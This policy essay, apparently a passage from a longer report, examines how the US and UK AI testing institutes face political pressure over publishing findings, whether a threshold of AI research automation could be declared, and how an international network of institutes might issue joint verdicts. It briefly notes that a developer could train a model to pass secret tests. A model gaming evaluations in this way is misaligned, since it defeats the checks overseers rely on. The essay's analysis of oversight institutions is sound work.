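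The wording of 2025 doesn't prove that CAISI had changed much in practice, and the events of 2026 are better evidence. FedScoop judged its main role "more or less the same" as before. MacKenzie, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties.

### The American record, April to November 2026

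In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns would have had to judge a former employer, which was a fair objection to the appointment, but the White House could have raised it before Burns started. In the same month, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run CAISI, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

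In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason. The testing continued, so on its own this is weak evidence of political pressure.

The White House was undecided that month. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes an administration that had set out to free AI from government but was now preparing to act as gatekeeper, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become so good at finding security flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump then postponed signing a testing order because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, he signed Executive Order 14409. Alarming findings can evidently lead this administration to act, at least when they concern hacking.

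A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The stated worry was that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a reasonable ground for holding back some details, and CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share results inside government. Still, the White House could stop the institute from publishing without a statute or a public explanation, and that would rule out a public declaration that AI research has been automated.

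The halt wasn't total. On 17 July CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, which NIST (2026) illustrates with a chart of how the best American and Chinese models have improved over time. Later that month CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Fear of helping hackers can't easily explain why officials released these assessments, because anyone could download the models or would soon be able to. The race with China explains it better. So does the fact that CAISI tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers and needs no such agreement for a Chinese model with public weights.

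In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If the reports are right, CAISI dropped a task that the Action Plan had specifically given it, which looks more like disorder than a plan to shield American companies.

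Some of the people who most want to win the AI race wanted CAISI to resume publishing its reports. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish as far as possible. He argued that open findings help American developers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). This is a good argument for publishing the results of security tests, but it would be harder to make for a finding that might slow an American company down.

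Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department would name a new director within weeks. Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had pushed Fall out. Neither account is easy to check, but the new director hadn't arrived by 8 November, when Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was still acting director. Whatever the reason for the vacancy, an acting head with another large job is badly placed to fight for an unwelcome report.

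CBS News (2026) reported that by 10 September the White House had still not published its August framework for testing new models. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials have a reason to hide the tests, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who decides and how a company can object. While the whole framework stays secret, outsiders can't know whether officials have moved a threshold after seeing a result.

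On 29 September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary, "morally binding" pact with Trump, the one Londono discussed for the Cato Institute. Companies agree to have outside auditors check their controls. These auditors could add people and money that CAISI lacks, but companies can apparently choose them and needn't publish what they find, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump also promised a board to oversee safety but didn't name its members, and the administration hasn't explained how it will check that companies comply.

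Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). That month he also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead. Most governments would want somebody to coordinate so many agencies, and Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. But the stated purpose of the people now closest to him on AI is to lead the race, and CAISI's findings will probably reach him through them.

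A plan that became public on 12 October would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which is believable after a year in which two departments and several White House offices shared the work. By early November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. In its story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

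Cairncross or his office was involved in several of these events, and his office also asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued as early as June that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Nobody has shown that an official suppressed a particular finding, on research automation or anything else, but the record shows that CAISI couldn't publish such a finding unless the White House let it.

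### The British government's stake

AISI's founding mission, to minimise surprise, favours speaking up, but the government's growth plans create pressure to stay silent. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, called for British national champions at the frontier of AI and for regulators to report every year on what they had done to help AI-driven growth. AISI isn't a regulator, but it belonged to the department responsible for the plan.

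A month later the same department changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The announcement's headline was about tackling AI security risks to "unleash growth", and the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced that the department would work with Anthropic, a company its own institute had to test, to find uses for AI in public services. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, insisted that AISI's work wouldn't change. On research automation he seems to have been right, since the institute kept loss of control on its agenda and kept publishing. In July 2026, while CAISI was under orders to pause, the AI Security Institute was publishing hacking scores for new models, and in August its report on Mythos 5 embarrassed Anthropic.

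By 12 October 2026 the government was promoting AI's economic benefits and warning of its dangers in the same press release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers hoped that AI would "drive good growth and reindustrialisation". They also announced plans for serious incidents involving autonomous agents and support for British firms that verify claims about AI systems. Kanishka Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. AISI is listed as one of the four bodies that issued the release. This may only be because releases usually list everyone whose work they mention, but an institute that puts its name to ministers' announcements will find it a little harder to contradict them.

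Burnham's plan for an international agreement has given the government a reason to want alarming findings. Other countries are more likely to sign a "Manchester Compact" if experts think AI is escaping human control, and the directors' letter of November helped to make that case. AISI gains too, because the plan gives it the job of writing standards and advising other countries. These incentives could affect the directors' judgement even if nobody put pressure on them, because people who believe in a policy tend to read uncertain evidence in its favour.

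The letter's hedged wording suggests that the effect was modest. A body writing to order would probably have given Burnham a better headline.

Britain also has reasons to avoid offending any particular company or government. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the US and China but "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If AISI announced that a named American company had automated its research, the company could withhold its next model, and the US government might back it. Warning about AI in general carries much less risk. The most likely bias in Britain is therefore towards warnings about the whole industry, like the November letter, and away from a verdict on any one company.

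### Protections that other public bodies have

The Associated Press compares CAISI with the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. A carmaker can't easily keep its score from being published by complaining to the White House. Other bodies whose findings embarrass governments have more specific protections, which have a mixed record.

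A fixed term better protects the head of an agency from political retaliation when the President cannot end it early. The Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who is responsible for the American jobs figures, has a four-year term, but the law allows the President to cut it short. On 1 August 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours of a weak jobs report, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged. The Comptroller General, who audits the federal government for Congress, has a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. In January 2020 the Comptroller General's office found that Trump's budget office had broken the law by withholding military aid from Ukraine. Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General at the time, stayed in the post until his term ran out at the end of 2025.

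The jobs figures had another protection, which did hold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its publication dates in advance, and its next monthly report came out on schedule on 5 September, with worse numbers than the report that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Officials could have interfered with the figures, but everyone would have noticed a missing report.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts of the public finances, but in 2022 it needed a minister's request to publish them. It gave Kwasi Kwarteng a draft on his first day as Chancellor that September, and he announced about £45 billion of tax cuts later that month without asking for an updated forecast to publish. The price of government bonds fell so sharply that the Bank of England had to step in. A 2024 law now requires the OBR to publish its own assessment if a government announces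 measures of that size without one. AISI is in roughly the position the OBR was in in 2022, since its directors' letter was published because Burnham asked for it.

A separate budget can protect an agency from Congress or the Treasury, but not from its own head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress can't cut off its funding each year. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, also Trump's budget chief, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the next quarter, and ordered staff to stop most of their work. The UK's National Audit Office has protections for both its budget and its head. A parliamentary commission examines the budget, and the head serves a single ten-year term. In November 2020 the office reported that suppliers of protective equipment whom ministers, MPs and officials had referred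 to a priority lane were about ten times as likely to win a Covid contract as other suppliers.

AISI and CAISI have none of these protections. AISI has far more money than CAISI, but ministers control that as well. The most useful change would be to require both institutes to publish a judgement on research automation on fixed dates, say every March and September, whether or not their governments ask for one. They could keep sensitive evidence in a classified annex, but would still have to publish one of three answers: the threshold has been crossed, it has not been crossed, or there is not enough evidence to tell. In Britain this would need only a few lines in a bill. A US President could order it, but a successor could cancel the order, so legislation by Congress would be safer. An independent director would also help, but only if the law limited who could dismiss them.

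### Findings against interest

An institute's findings are most believable when they are inconvenient for its government. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has crossed the threshold. An institute under pressure to stay silent declares only 30% of real crossings and never declares one falsely. If it declares a crossing, the reader can be sure that one happened. If it stays silent, the reader should still think there is a 41% chance of a crossing, so they have learned very little.

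Pressure to declare that AI research has been automated makes an institute's declarations less reliable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has crossed that threshold, and the institute declares 95% of real crossings but also makes a declaration in 40% of the cases where there has been none. A declaration then raises the chance only to 70%. An announcement that nobody has crossed lowers it to 8%, so readers can rely on that announcement.

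In the United States, a CAISI report that named an American developer and described its research automation in as much detail as CAISI gave to GLM-5.2 would therefore be evidence that the institute can resist political pressure. The evidence would be stronger if the report appeared while the White House was arguing against foreign regulation. A report that a Chinese laboratory had crossed the threshold would be weak evidence.

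Another warning like November's would be weak evidence of AISI's independence, because it would help Burnham. A better sign would be an AISI statement, in the months before the G20 summit of November 2027, that the evidence for acceleration had weakened or that no company had crossed the threshold. A verdict on a single company from which ministers were seeking investment would also be a better sign. Google DeepMind would be a hard case because it is the nearest thing Britain has to a national champion.

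How the institute and its staff are treated after a finding matters as much as the finding. A year later, the people who signed it should still have their jobs, and the institute should still have its budget and access to models. If an unwelcome finding reaches the public only through a leak or a lawsuit, that would show the staff reached an honest judgement but the institute wasn't free to publish it.

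## Whether several national institutes could declare it together

A single government would find it harder to stop an unwelcome finding if several institutes made it together. AISI and CAISI already belong to a network that could make a joint finding, though so far its members have mostly compared testing methods.

### The network

The network has ten members, the government AI testing bodies of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations" that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI.

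In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the member institutes renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. NIST announced in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

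UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what the members agreed on in San Diego, for example that a test needs a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that its results should come with estimates of uncertainty. The members left open how much testers should publish about their methods and couldn't agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

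The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote it for outside evaluators and plan to cover the capabilities of AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members do not set a threshold or judge a company in any of this work.

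### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that, on a set of school maths problems, the American team measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams shared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different methods to pick out the final answer. Once this was corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

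The second gap was on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had spent more time improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. Each score was right for its method, so the teams couldn't fix the gap by debugging. The highest score was about 1.13 times the lowest. If two institutes' estimates of a company's pace of progress differed by that much, one could be 1.9 times the old rate and the other 2.1, on opposite sides of a threshold of two.

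The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Every member except the US took part. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The AI grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

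The human graders were inconsistent too. A French and an English grader read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought theirs was detailed enough to act on. In South Korea, a reviewer changed their mind when grading the same answer again.

The same nine members ran the third exercise, on AI agents, in 2025. Singapore led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders disagreed with the two AI judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some disagreements were about what a task meant, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

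Britain led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU AI Office on two openly released models. The three teams agreed on a common set-up and then varied different settings, so the results give little indication of how far the teams would have differed on an identical test. Most of the settings had little effect, but results varied a lot by chance. On about half of the 79 tasks in one set, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A keyword search also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

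Doubling the computing limit for each attempt brought almost no extra successes. AISI later found the opposite for the best models of 2026, so a rule for testing one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

### Working in pairs

The closest precedent for a joint verdict on an unreleased model involves only two members, the UK and the US. They agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year their institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes ran separate tests in the same fields and published the results side by side. They compared the models with earlier ones but did not say whether either had crossed a threshold.

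The most recent bilateral agreements, from 2026, involve Germany and Australia. Germany isn't a member of the network in its own right, so a bilateral agreement can include a country that the network doesn't. Two governments can also exchange confidential material that neither would want to give to eight others.

### What a joint declaration would add

If CAISI had been assessing a company with four other institutes when the White House paused CAISI's public reports in June 2026, the other four could still have published, and readers would have noticed that CAISI was missing.

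The institutes could also pool staff, which would help CAISI most because its budget is so small. Other members could supply economists or measurement specialists, and could repeat AISI's calculations.

A developer can refuse AISI without losing much, but it would risk more by refusing a group that included the EU, whose AI Office can demand information by law. Acting as a group would help least when the US government was behind the refusal, as it was for a time in September 2026, because American companies depend more on their own government than on the other nine members.

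AISI and CAISI have agreements with leading developers, but most of the other members have none. The joint exercises avoided this problem by using mostly open-weight models, which can be tested without a company's permission. Even so, in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but they found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. They caution that the reports may leave out some of the work, and that Canada may have chosen its role. A declaration signed by ten institutes could still rest on the work of two.

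Secrecy rules would make this hard to fix. If a developer gives AISI its computing records in confidence, AISI can't share them with the institutes in Tokyo or Nairobi without the developer's consent, and EU law restricts what the AI Office may send abroad. In an article that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible while withholding details that could help people build weapons or hack systems. But how a company divides its chips is a commercial secret.

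Ten governments would also have to agree on the wording. The members' shared principles from San Diego are sensible, but hardly anyone would object to them. A statement that a named American company has automated its research would be far harder to agree on, particularly with CAISI taking part to advocate for US interests.

### Five institutes, one company

Suppose five institutes assess whether a developer has doubled its pace of progress. All five study the same public test scores and the developer's redacted report. The two with inside access also study its internal scores and computing records. The institutes have agreed to answer "crossed" if they see at least a 75% chance of a doubling, "not crossed" if they see 25% or less, and "can't tell" otherwise.

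The three outsiders estimate from the public evidence that progress is 2.1 times the old rate, with a standard error of 0.6. That gives a 57% chance that the rate has at least doubled, so they answer "can't tell". The two insiders estimate 2.4 times the old rate, with a standard error of 0.3. That gives a 91% chance, so they answer "crossed".

| Case | Answers | If all must agree | If the majority decides | If they publish the split |
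|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two insiders have the records | 2 "crossed", 3 "can't tell" | No verdict | "Can't tell" | Both answers, and what each group saw |
| One outsider decides to trust the insiders | 3 "crossed", 2 "can't tell" | No verdict | "Crossed" | The same, noting that one institute relied on others |
| All five have the records, but one government orders silence | 4 "crossed", 1 no answer | No verdict | "Crossed" | Four answers and one gap |

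Unanimity gives every government a veto. The institutes could still publish a statement that all five accept, perhaps that AI "is contributing to faster progress at some companies", which would be true but almost useless to a minister.

Majority voting removes the veto, but it lets the three institutes with the least evidence outvote the two with the most. In the second case, the headline changes from "can't tell" to "crossed" only because one institute has decided to trust two others, even though nobody has learned anything new about the company.

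The choice of rule would matter even if all five institutes were equally well informed. Suppose each answers only "crossed" or "not crossed", works independently and is right 80% of the time. If the company has crossed the threshold, all five will say so only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while at least three will say so 94% of the time. If it hasn't, all five will wrongly declare a crossing about once in 3,000 cases, and at least three will do so about 6% of the time. Declarations that required unanimity would therefore be very believable, but the institutes would miss about two-thirds of real crossings.

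These figures assume that the institutes make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty count from the company, they would probably all be wrong, and their joint declaration would be little more reliable than a declaration by one institute.

Publishing the split seems best for a declaration with no legal force. Readers would learn that both institutes with the records think the company has crossed the threshold, and that no institute thinks it hasn't. But the company could quote the other three institutes, and its critics could quote these two. Jonathan Van-Tam had a similar worry about giving ministers several competing opinions during Covid. The institutes could reduce the problem by saying in the first sentence which of them had seen the records.

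### The September 2026 statement

Leaders have begun to discuss what should follow such a verdict. On 21 September 2026 a group of presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers published a joint statement, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text. They made three requests:

1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
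2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region to get access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first list of signatories covers 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Five of the network's ten members are on the first list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Commission. The leaders of the US and UK, whose institutes have the best access to the companies, are not on it.

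The leaders didn't mention the institutes or their network. They also didn't say who would decide that a threshold had been crossed, or whether AI research automation would count as one. The institutes could take on that role, since a new international body would need somebody to examine the evidence before it called a meeting.

Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute wanted the leaders to move faster. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. Brakel (2026), the institute's policy director, responded to the leaders' statement in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, calling for immediate limits on a practice the statement doesn't mention.

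Burnham's later plan for a "Manchester Compact" gives a job to only one institute, AISI, which would publish the new standards. If AISI wants other countries to accept its research automation threshold, it could ask the network to test the threshold first.

### What the next joint exercise would need to test

The members plan to work on agents next, which fits research automation well. They would first need to know whether separate teams reach the same figure from the same company records. To test this, the organisers could write records for an invented company whose research pace has risen by a factor of exactly 1.8, with AI responsible for half of the rise. Each institute would submit its estimate before seeing anyone else's. Because the records are invented, no developer would have to give permission, and Kenya and Canada could do the whole analysis themselves. Adan and colleagues recommend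 a similar exercise, in which every participant leads a part and may publish its own results.

A second test would check whether graders from several countries agree on what "led by AI" means. They could sort the same few hundred records of research work, including ambiguous ones in which a person suggests an idea in one line and an agent designs the experiment. Suppose one team finds that AI led 26% of the work, and another team disagrees with it on 15% of the records. If all those disagreements went the same way, the second team's figure would be either 11% or 41%. With a threshold of 40%, the two teams could issue opposite declarations.

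The institutes would also have to run agents on real research tasks. In the third exercise, attempts beyond about the fifth did little to reduce uncertainty, so five attempts per task is a reasonable minimum. Each institute should use its own instructions at first, because the 2024 reading test showed how much instructions can change a score. Someone should also check whether a broken test environment caused each failed attempt.

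The hardest question is how much inside access matters. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point in its title that access doesn't guarantee useful results. The organisers could give half of the institutes the invented company's full records and the other half a copy redacted as heavily as Anthropic's published METR report. If only the first half got close to 1.8, the institutes could work out which redacted records had made the difference and ask real developers for those before signing anything together.
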